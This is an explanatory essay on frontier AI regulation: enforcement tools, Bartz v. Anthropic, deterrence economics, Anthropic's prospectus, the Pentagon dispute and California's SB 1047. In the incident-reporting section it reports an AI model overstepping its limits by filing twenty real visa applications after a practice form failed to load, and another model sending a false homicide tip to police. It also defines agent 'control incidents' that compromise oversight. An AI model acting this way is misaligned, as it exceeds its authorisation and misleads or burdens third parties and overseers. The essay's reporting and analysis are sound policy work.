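# Why AI developers and their investors may resist regulation, and how accountability for AI deployment can be enforced

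## What rules on AI deployment are, and how they are enforced

Rules on AI deployment are legal duties on companies that make AI systems available for use. Deployment includes release to the public, sale to business customers and use inside the company that built the system. Depending on the rule, a company may have to test a model before release, publish its safety plans, report accidents to the authorities or compensate people its product harms. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws identify them by the computing power they use in training, and sometimes also by revenue.

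Frontier developers and their investors have money and market position at stake in these rules. How much depends on how a duty is worded, who can enforce it, and whether enforcement leads to a payment or a change to the product.

### Developers, backers and enforcers

Training a frontier model costs more than a young company earns from sales, so developers depend on investors. Venture funds buy stakes early and profit when they can sell them for more. Founders also hold shares, often with extra voting power. Cloud and chip companies gain both as investors and as suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three rent out the data centres on which models run. Nvidia has invested in developers that buy its chips. When a developer lists on a stock exchange, it takes on public shareholders and has to tell them what could go wrong. Anthropic warned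 in its listing documents that it would probably remain a target of disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said that a federal investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The most active enforcers in the United States are the state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, who can investigate companies and sue them on the state's behalf. They often act together. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and twenty colleagues sent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a joint comment on its proposed policy for AI outputs. The FTC, the federal consumer protection and competition agency, can take action against any "unfair or deceptive" business practice, so it doesn't need an AI statute to pursue an AI company. Licensing agencies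 control permits for particular activities, such as running driverless taxis. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national data protection authorities enforce privacy law. Private plaintiffs can also sue in most countries.

### Promises, duties and the moment of release

Unlike a voluntary promise, a binding rule is a legal duty that somebody can punish a company for breaching. According to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026), technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House in late September 2026, and the FTC's plan to investigate AI companies became public one day later. Six frontier developers are parties to the accord. The government may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White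 House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Voluntary promises can gain some legal force, because if a company advertises a safeguard and does not keep it, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deception.

Some government demands fall between a voluntary promise and a legal duty. On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its leaders called this "not optional", but they named no penalty for a company that stays silent (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A developer that wants the government's goodwill may well comply anyway, but goodwill is a weak basis for a safety rule. A president's order is also a weak basis, because a later president can revoke it. In early 2024 the Biden administration began requiring developers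 to hand over safety test results under a defence production law (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the underlying order a year later.

Binding rules also differ in when they apply. Licences, mandatory tests and disclosure duties apply before release. They suit harms that are irreversible, or so large that the company would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court might award. However, they require a regulator to judge in advance what counts as safe, usually knowing less about the system than its developer does, and they delay harmless products along with dangerous ones. Penalties and damages apply after harm occurs. They let the developer choose its precautions, which is an advantage when the developer knows best, but they deter only if victims can trace the harm to its cause and the company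 can pay.

This division became less clear in 2026, because models caused trouble before they were released. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed twenty visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. A rule that took effect only on public release would not have applied to the episode.

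### Finding out what happened

An incident report is a notice to the authorities that a system has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. A single incident may be a fluke, but a large collection of reports can show which safeguards fail repeatedly, and Hoefer argues that evaluators, insurers and courts could all draw on it. Three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such reports in October 2026. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company. The agencies deal separately with cases in which an outsider tricks the model. They also ask developers to report near-misses, and to preserve logs, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause before restarting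 it.

Incident reporting is weak because it depends on the company. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of the delay. A full report also sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor could use, so a cautious company lawyer will prefer a short one. One answer is to reward reporting. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item by the software vendor Emergent, reports that the Super Intelligence Force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That is thin sourcing for an important change. Even if the report is right, leniency from regulators would not by itself stop an injured person from suing.

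Regulators can use a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce, to get information a company has not volunteered. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent its version, the civil investigative demand, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked about security incidents and safeguards. The agency also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which can help show whether a company deceived customers about what it does. Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them. A subpoena gathers evidence for a case the agency may bring much later or not at all, and does not itself require a company to fix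 anything.

### Making a company pay or stop

A civil penalty is a sum that a company pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. Legislators usually set it per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The penalty fails to deter when the total is less than the company earned by breaking the law. The FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first act of deception, and has to wait until the company breaks an existing order or a specific rule.

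An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It can apply directly to the product, and a judge can grant a temporary one before the case is decided. But the plaintiff has to persuade the judge to grant it, and the order has to be specific enough to obey. For example, a court can enforce an order to stop serving a model to children, but it would need a technical standard to enforce an order to make the model safe.

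Most cases end in settlement. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as an order so that it can punish a breach. (The FTC can also issue consent orders without a court.) These settlements can require outside audits. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its shops, requires independent third-party assessments, which the privacy group EPIC counted among the essential measures. Meta's settlement over harm to young users is similar. Long-term supervision is the weak point, because the company usually pays the auditor and controls much of what the auditor sees, and a breach has no consequence until an enforcer proves it.

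Suspending a permit works much faster, because the company can't legally operate without it. California's motor vehicle regulator took Cruise's driverless cars off public roads this way in 2023. But this works only where a permit is required, and a developer in the United States doesn't need one to release a general-purpose model. Recalls, in which a safety agency has the manufacturer repair or withdraw a product already in use, are also limited. US recall powers cover particular classes of product, such as cars and medical devices, and a chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from everyone in an afternoon. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people have copies and a recall won't reach all of them.

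### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model that it built on misused data. The FTC first did this in 2021, to Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's (2021) summary of its complaint, Everalbum turned on face recognition by default for all mobile users outside three US states and the European Union, and gave them no way to turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data of users who had not consented and, according to the law firm Skadden (2021), any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

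Earlier FTC settlements had let companies such as Facebook and Google keep the technology they had built from wrongly acquired data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum that Everalbum would now have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but forfeiture takes away the model it broke the law to build. Because the order includes the words "in part", a company cannot save a model by showing that most of the training data was clean. Under the same wording, a frontier developer could lose a very expensive model over one tainted source.

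Neither of the two best-known deletion orders applied to a product at the centre of a company's business. The Register's *Privacy pilfering project punished by FTC purge penalty* (2021) noted that Everalbum had shut down its photo app in August 2020, before the order. The technology was also used beyond the app, and the law firm Weil described a separate class action against Paravision over a face recognition model built from Ever users' photos. The FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for five years. Rite Aid said it had tried the system in a limited number of stores and had stopped more than three years earlier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*.

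The FTC's present leadership is warier of orders that restrict AI products. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, the agency is to review all its final orders and seek to change or set aside those that "unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells). In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant that subscribers could use to generate fake reviews. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews. The FTC found that the original complaint had not shown a violation, and that condemning a tool because someone might misuse it was inconsistent with the law.

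Rytr had no model to delete under that order, so the reversal does not settle whether the FTC would order a deletion today, but the reasoning behind it gives a hint. According to Inside Privacy, Chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks the agency should police AI providers through its established authority over deception. Everalbum's broken promises would fit that approach well, while a case based only on a risky use of the technology would probably fit it less well.

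### Fixed damages and Bartz v. Anthropic

An injured person can bring a private lawsuit for damages without first convincing an agency that the case is worth bringing. The usual obstacle is proving what they lost and that the defendant caused it, which may cost more than the loss itself. Some statutes, including US copyright law, remove part of this burden by setting a sum per violation, and *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how quickly these sums add up.

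Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have lawfully bought but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). In August 2025 the parties agreed to settle the remaining claims, which concerned the downloads, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

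The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a payment of about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. Anthropic's exposure would have been about $362 million at that minimum and about $72 billion at the statutory maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 a work. Authors did not have to show any lost sales. By April 2026 claimants had come forward for 91.3 per cent of the works, a very high rate for a class action.

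The case shows several limits of fixed damages. They were available only for books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, which excluded many authors whose work was in the pirated collections. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives a payment of $3,127 per claimed work after fees, which authors with a current publishing contract generally split equally with the publisher. Two groups of lawyers and one class member filed appeals in August. The court also noted that a multi-billion-dollar verdict might not be upheld, because other courts have said that statutory damages claimed by a very large class may violate due process.

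The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated copies but had little effect on its models. One objector wanted the models deleted, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California replied that this went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. Anthropic stated that the pirated datasets were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The authors kept their right to sue over what the models produce and over any future conduct. The payment did not keep investors away either. Three months after the settlement was approved, Anthropic was pitching one of the largest share offerings in history.

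When legislators draft an AI law, what they count as a violation matters as much as the penalty for each one. A fixed penalty of $1,000 would be trivial if it applied to each unsafe model, but if it applied to each affected user, a service with 100 million affected users would owe $100 billion, which a court might well be reluctant to impose.

In *Bartz* the company paid, but making its executives pay is harder because they don't owe the company's debts. An enforcer normally has to show that the individual took part in the unlawful conduct or had the authority to control it. For a money award, the FTC normally also has to show that the individual had some degree of knowledge. Personal liability is attractive because it applies to the people who decide whether to release a model, even at a company that can absorb any likely fine. But large companies spread decisions across many people, and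 they often insure their executives or cover their legal costs. Sworn testimony is one way to establish who knew what. The FTC was demanding such testimony from Anthropic's executives in October 2026, which is well short of accusing any of them.

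## Why developers and investors have reasons to oppose binding rules, and reasons to accept them

A company that wants to release a model before the law allows can compare the gain with the likely punishment. The economist Gary Becker formalised that comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Early release is profitable if the gain is greater than the chance of a sanction multiplied by the size of the sanction. Real companies also care about their reputation, and some obey laws simply because they are laws, but the formula shows how large a penalty must be to deter a company that considers only money.

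Suppose a law requires a 60-day safety review of a model that would bring in $10 million a day. If the delay costs the company only those days' sales, its gain from skipping the review (G) is at most $600 million. A $1 million penalty, the maximum per violation under California's frontier AI law, can't outweigh that even if the company is certain to pay it. A penalty of 3 per cent of annual turnover might, since it comes to $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. If the company sees an 80 per cent chance of paying, it expects to lose $720 million and is better off waiting for the review, but at a 50 per cent chance it expects to lose $450 million and is better off skipping it.

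The true gain is usually well below $600 million, because many customers will still buy the model 60 days later and because sales are not profit. If the delay permanently costs the company $200 million, the $900 million penalty deters it when the chance of having to pay is above about 22 per cent. This is also why companies lobby over matters that look procedural. Reporting duties, whistleblower protections and an agency's budget all raise p, so a company can weaken a law by opposing them, even if the stated fine stays the same.

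### Losses that fall on outsiders

Deterrence depends on the company being able to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will take too few precautions and too many risks, and will buy too little insurance. For example, a company with assets of $1 billion loses the same amount whether it does $1 billion of harm or $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the first $1 billion.

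Limited liability has a similar effect on investors, who can lose the money they put in but don't owe the company's debts. Say an investor puts 100 into a developer, with a 20 per cent chance of getting back 1,000 and an 80 per cent chance of getting back nothing. The investor expects to get back 200, a gain of 100. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the developer's system does 3,000 of harm to outsiders, in cases where the investor loses the 100 anyway. The expected harm is 150, so the investment has an expected net loss of 50 for society as a whole, even though the investor still expects to gain 100.

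In this example, making investors bear part of the harm would change their decision only if they had to cover more than 2,000 of the 3,000. Compulsory insurance could work better, because a fair premium of 150 would turn the investor's expected gain into a loss before anything went wrong. But an insurer would need to estimate the 5 per cent risk, and nobody has the data to do that for a new kind of accident. This difficulty is one of the better arguments for rules that apply before release.

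How much the problem affects frontier developers depends on the harm. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. It could therefore pay the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement many times over. Ordinary liability should still deter such a company from ordinary harms, but it would deter much less if the harm were a pandemic. Smaller companies run out of money far sooner. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI, which had faced lawsuits over users' deaths, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

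### Rivals, voters and regulators

Competition can push the gain from early release back up. A business customer that signs with a rival during a 60-day review may stay with that rival for years, so the delay costs more than 60 days of sales. Each developer may prefer that all of them test for longer, but still release early because it expects the others to. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

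A binding rule can end this kind of race by restraining all competitors at once. But if the rule covers only some of them, those companies have a good reason to fight it.

They also have an advantage over the public in lobbying. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little at stake. Suppose a rule costs five developers $200 million each and saves 100 million people $20 each. The rule is worth having, since the public gains $2 billion and the developers lose $1 billion. But each developer can justify spending tens of millions of dollars to stop it, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon campaigning for it to save $20. Such rules can still pass, since advocacy groups and wealthy donors sometimes organise on the public's behalf.

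George Stigler, another economist, added that industries often want regulation. A company can't forbid newcomers to enter its market, but a government can, for instance by requiring an expensive licence. Stigler concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run for its benefit. Dickinson (2026) quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future* to warn that large technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. This is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it should oversee. On Stigler's theory, an established developer may benefit most from a rule that it can easily meet but a newcomer can't.

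### What Anthropic told its investors

Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of the documents for a share offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, became public on 26 October. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

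Anthropic told investors that regulation could hurt its business, even regulation it had asked for. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the policies it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic also wrote that regulators had used its safety disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny, and might demand more of it than of "less transparent competitors". If so, a developer has a reason to disclose as little as possible until the law makes everyone disclose. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also warned that tighter rules in the West could let companies in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster.

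Some of the risks were already active disputes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the Pentagon case described below, the FTC's inquiry and a possible return of export controls. Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could also attract antitrust scrutiny. The company said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway.

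A prospectus is about losses to shareholders. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus written for the public. The complaint is fair, but it should be directed at securities law, which requires companies to report on the investor's 100 but not on the outsiders' 3,000.

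Risk statements are better evidence of how rules could cost a company money than of what the company wants. Lawyers list whatever might go wrong, and a company can favour a rule that it lists as a risk.

Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to make it avoid those costs. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects. Investors' influence comes mostly from the share price and the company's need for more capital. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Before the listing, analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to watch whether stronger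 safeguards could slow product releases.

A company's shares do not always fall when its chief executive calls for regulation. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, circulated an essay calling for significant federal regulation, and the company's shares rose sharply the same day (Nitzberg, 2026, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*). One day's trading can't show that the essay contributed to the rise.

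### The public case against binding rules

Developers' public arguments against rules are about the effects on everyone else, and rarely about the financial cost to themselves. Several of these arguments are good.

The most common objection to binding rules is that each state may write its own. A developer that serves the same model in every US state can't easily obey fifty laws that each define a frontier model, a serious incident or an adequate test differently. In practice it has to follow the strictest law on every point, so one state's legislature ends up governing people in other states who never voted for it. Conflicting forms and deadlines also take up time that staff could spend testing models. The objection is much weaker when states copy each other's laws, because a company can then write one safety plan and file it in several states.

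Compliance costs burden small firms more than large ones. A legal and testing team that costs $5 million a year is less than 0.02 per cent of a $30 billion turnover, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. Legislators usually respond by exempting small developers, often by setting a computing-power threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly, because a frontier model this year is ordinary a few years later. The rule then covers smaller firms that may lack the means to comply. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, and would include the models they use only internally.

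Thresholds can also miss models they were meant to cover. Ball notes that many would have missed some frontier models because they predate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a later stage of training. This supports the broader argument that legislators act before they know enough. Dickinson traces a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation from the printing press to ChatGPT. On this view, regulators can't gather the detailed knowledge needed to write good rules for a fast-changing technology, and mistakes last because rules are slow to amend. General law already forbids fraud and compensates people for negligence, whatever technology is involved, and courts can extend it case by case, based on the facts of actual disputes.

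That approach suits a chatbot that defames someone, but it is little help with harms that are irreversible or too large to compensate. Waiting can also leave governments with fewer options. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Legislators don't know how dangerous the next models will be, so they risk regulating either too early or too late. The case for waiting depends on early rules being harder to undo than the effects of delay.

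Competition with China is the argument against binding rules with the highest stakes. If American rules slow American developers, Chinese developers may catch up or take the lead, with military as well as commercial consequences. Users could also switch to foreign models that American regulators have less control over, and the rules would then not improve safety. Barnett, who favours preparing for strong restraints, accepts that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint would need international verification. But the argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A long pause in training could cause a country to lose its lead, while a duty to report accidents takes up some of a developer's staff time. A country can also apply its release rules to every model sold there, including foreign ones.

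### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The remaining objection is that officials will misuse whatever power they get. A government that can withhold permission to release a model can also use that power to punish a company for its opinions. Opponents of regulation can point to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was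 a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The label also prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the courts have so far disagreed about them. A federal court in California suspended one in March and held in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The judge noted that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic while calling it a threat.

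The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge to the other designation, declined in April to suspend it. MeriTalk quotes the judges as weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the department obtains AI during a military conflict. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the court upheld the designation on 25 September. The majority in the 2-1 decision found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a security risk.

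Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

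Like the Pentagon, the Commerce Department has used such powers. In June 2026 an order from the department led Anthropic to take two models offline, according to Fortune (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told the magazine that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research.

The Pentagon can reply that any customer may refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes. That would justify ending its own contracts, but the designation also restricted other companies. The episode shows that officials may turn a security power against a company that disagrees with them. It is weaker as an argument against AI regulation, because the designation that survived rested on a 2018 procurement law, and the lack of a federal AI statute did not protect Anthropic. An AI law would make this kind of abuse easier if it gave officials an open-ended power to block "unsafe" models, and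 harder if it provided for published criteria, advance notice and a quick appeal to a judge.

### Reasons to accept rules

Some of the same facts give a large developer reasons to support regulation. The $5 million compliance team that would ruin a start-up is a cheap way for a large developer to keep out future competitors. A disclosure law would also make rivals disclose what a more open company already discloses at its own expense, removing the disadvantage that Anthropic described to its investors.

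Legal certainty is also worth money to developers. Without a statute, a developer learns what counts as reasonable care when a jury decides that it fell short. Ball proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies and, in return, protecting them from tort liability when customers misuse their models. A company might well accept inspections on those terms, although injured people would lose a possible defendant. Timing is another reason to accept rules. In *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, the venture capital firm Tusk Ventures tells AI companies that the present regulatory environment is "probably the most permissive it will ever be". It doubts that campaign donations and attack ads will be enough to stop new laws, and advises companies to work out what they need and get it into legislators' drafts.

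An accident at one careless AI company could turn customers and legislators against all developers, so careful developers have an interest in rules for careless ones. Lansing quotes Anthropic telling investors that a safety controversy could do it significant damage "regardless of fault".

Employees can push in the same direction. People who can build frontier models are scarce and can leave for a rival, so managers have to take their views seriously. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people inside the company had raised concerns about catastrophic risk. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, sees the federal bill Anthropic drafted in 2026 as a response to public alarm that the company's leaders and its current and former staff had helped create.

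Finally, some executives and investors may believe that the technology is dangerous and want the government to restrain it, including at their own company. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape AI's future, "not any one company or organization". This statement is too general to commit OpenAI to much, but it may still be sincere.

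### Research on company influence

Evidence on how much companies shape AI policy is thin. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Asked about channels of industry influence, 15 named agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 named direct advocacy, and 10 named influence over academic research. The interviews took place before most of the laws and disputes of 2025 and 2026, and they show how often experts worried about a channel, not how much it changed policy. A 2025 paper by Yew and Judge describes a subtler method, in which companies use technical claims about AI safety to steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour them.

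US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they issue a rule, and companies could in theory use the comments to swamp officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in a larger study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, published in November 2026. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and analysed the 2,664 that remained after removing short submissions, duplicates and supplementary material. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against human-annotated documents.

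In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving the formal argument to their associations. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work. Only ten of the 38 commenters who made 55 per cent of such citations were businesses.

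Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with information. They also suggest that industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic, given how little evidence industry cites. The data can't establish this, because a company may know things from running its own systems that it has no publication to cite. The study also didn't test whether agencies followed the comments, and companies have other routes to officials, including lobbying, congressional testimony and the press. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that even a rule that matched a company's wishes would not prove capture, because the regulator might have reached the same view independently.

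A developer's motives are just as hard to infer from its policy positions. Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. It may have thought the second bill was better drafted, or it may have preferred a law it could already satisfy. Anthropic's federal bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill's text is consistent with what Merchant allows is the most generous reading, that people with genuine fears want the government to be able to step in, but also with Merchant's dismissal of it as "a bad joke".

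Opposition is also hard to interpret, because companies that oppose only badly written rules may use the same arguments as companies that oppose every rule. A company's actions are more telling when it supports a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its rivals, or takes precautions before any law requires them. Comparing what its lobbyists ask for in private with what its executives say in public also helps. None of these tests is conclusive, because a company can safely endorse a strict bill it expects to fail.

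## California and New York laws on frontier AI: from SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two California bills show more clearly what developers object to, because the same legislator wrote both and the second requires much less. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models and let the state sue for damages, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, had neither provision, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto. New York's legislature also passed a strict bill, the RAISE Act, which the governor softened before signing.

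### How SB 1047 would have worked

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined these as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also included harm on the same scale from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, and other harms of comparable severity.

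Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally except for training, testing and legal compliance.

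SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo independent compliance audits every year from 2026 and to send the attorney general an annual statement signed by a senior executive. They would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if it had hurt nobody. Data-centre operators would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

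SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for an injunction, damages and punitive damages. Civil penalties would have been available only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model with $1 billion in training compute costs, that is $100 million and then $300 million. Even after a catastrophe, the state would have had to prove a violation to hold the developer liable under the bill. For most of the safety duties, that meant showing that the developer had not taken reasonable care, and a court could compare its precautions with those of other developers.

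### The fight over SB 1047

Advocacy groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, and trade associations led the opposition, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations registered as opponents.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener's office pointed out in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Wiener added that the bill would only require developers to formalise safety tests they had already promised to carry out. Kwon's argument about federal regulation would have applied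 equally to a much weaker state law.

Meta published the weights of its models, so it could neither supervise what other people did with them nor take them back. Legislators partly addressed this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and by making anyone who spent over $10 million on adapting a model responsible for the result. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, which can include removing a model's safeguards. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law should target harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and that the bill would hurt start-ups. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, so the main danger to them was that they might lose free models to build on.

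Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed during the summer. In July it asked legislators to remove most of the state enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred. Under its proposal, developers would write their own safety plans and be liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The legislature then replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. After these changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in techyes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

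Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill, while the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it (Recording Law, *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, 2026). Staff did not always agree with their employers. At least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter in favour, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Eight Californian members of Congress asked Newsom to reject the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical" (Mission Local).

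Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost instead of actual risk (Newsom, 2024). He argued that small specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also hold large models to strict standards even when they performed basic functions. He accepted that California could act alone and that it could not wait for a catastrophe to act.

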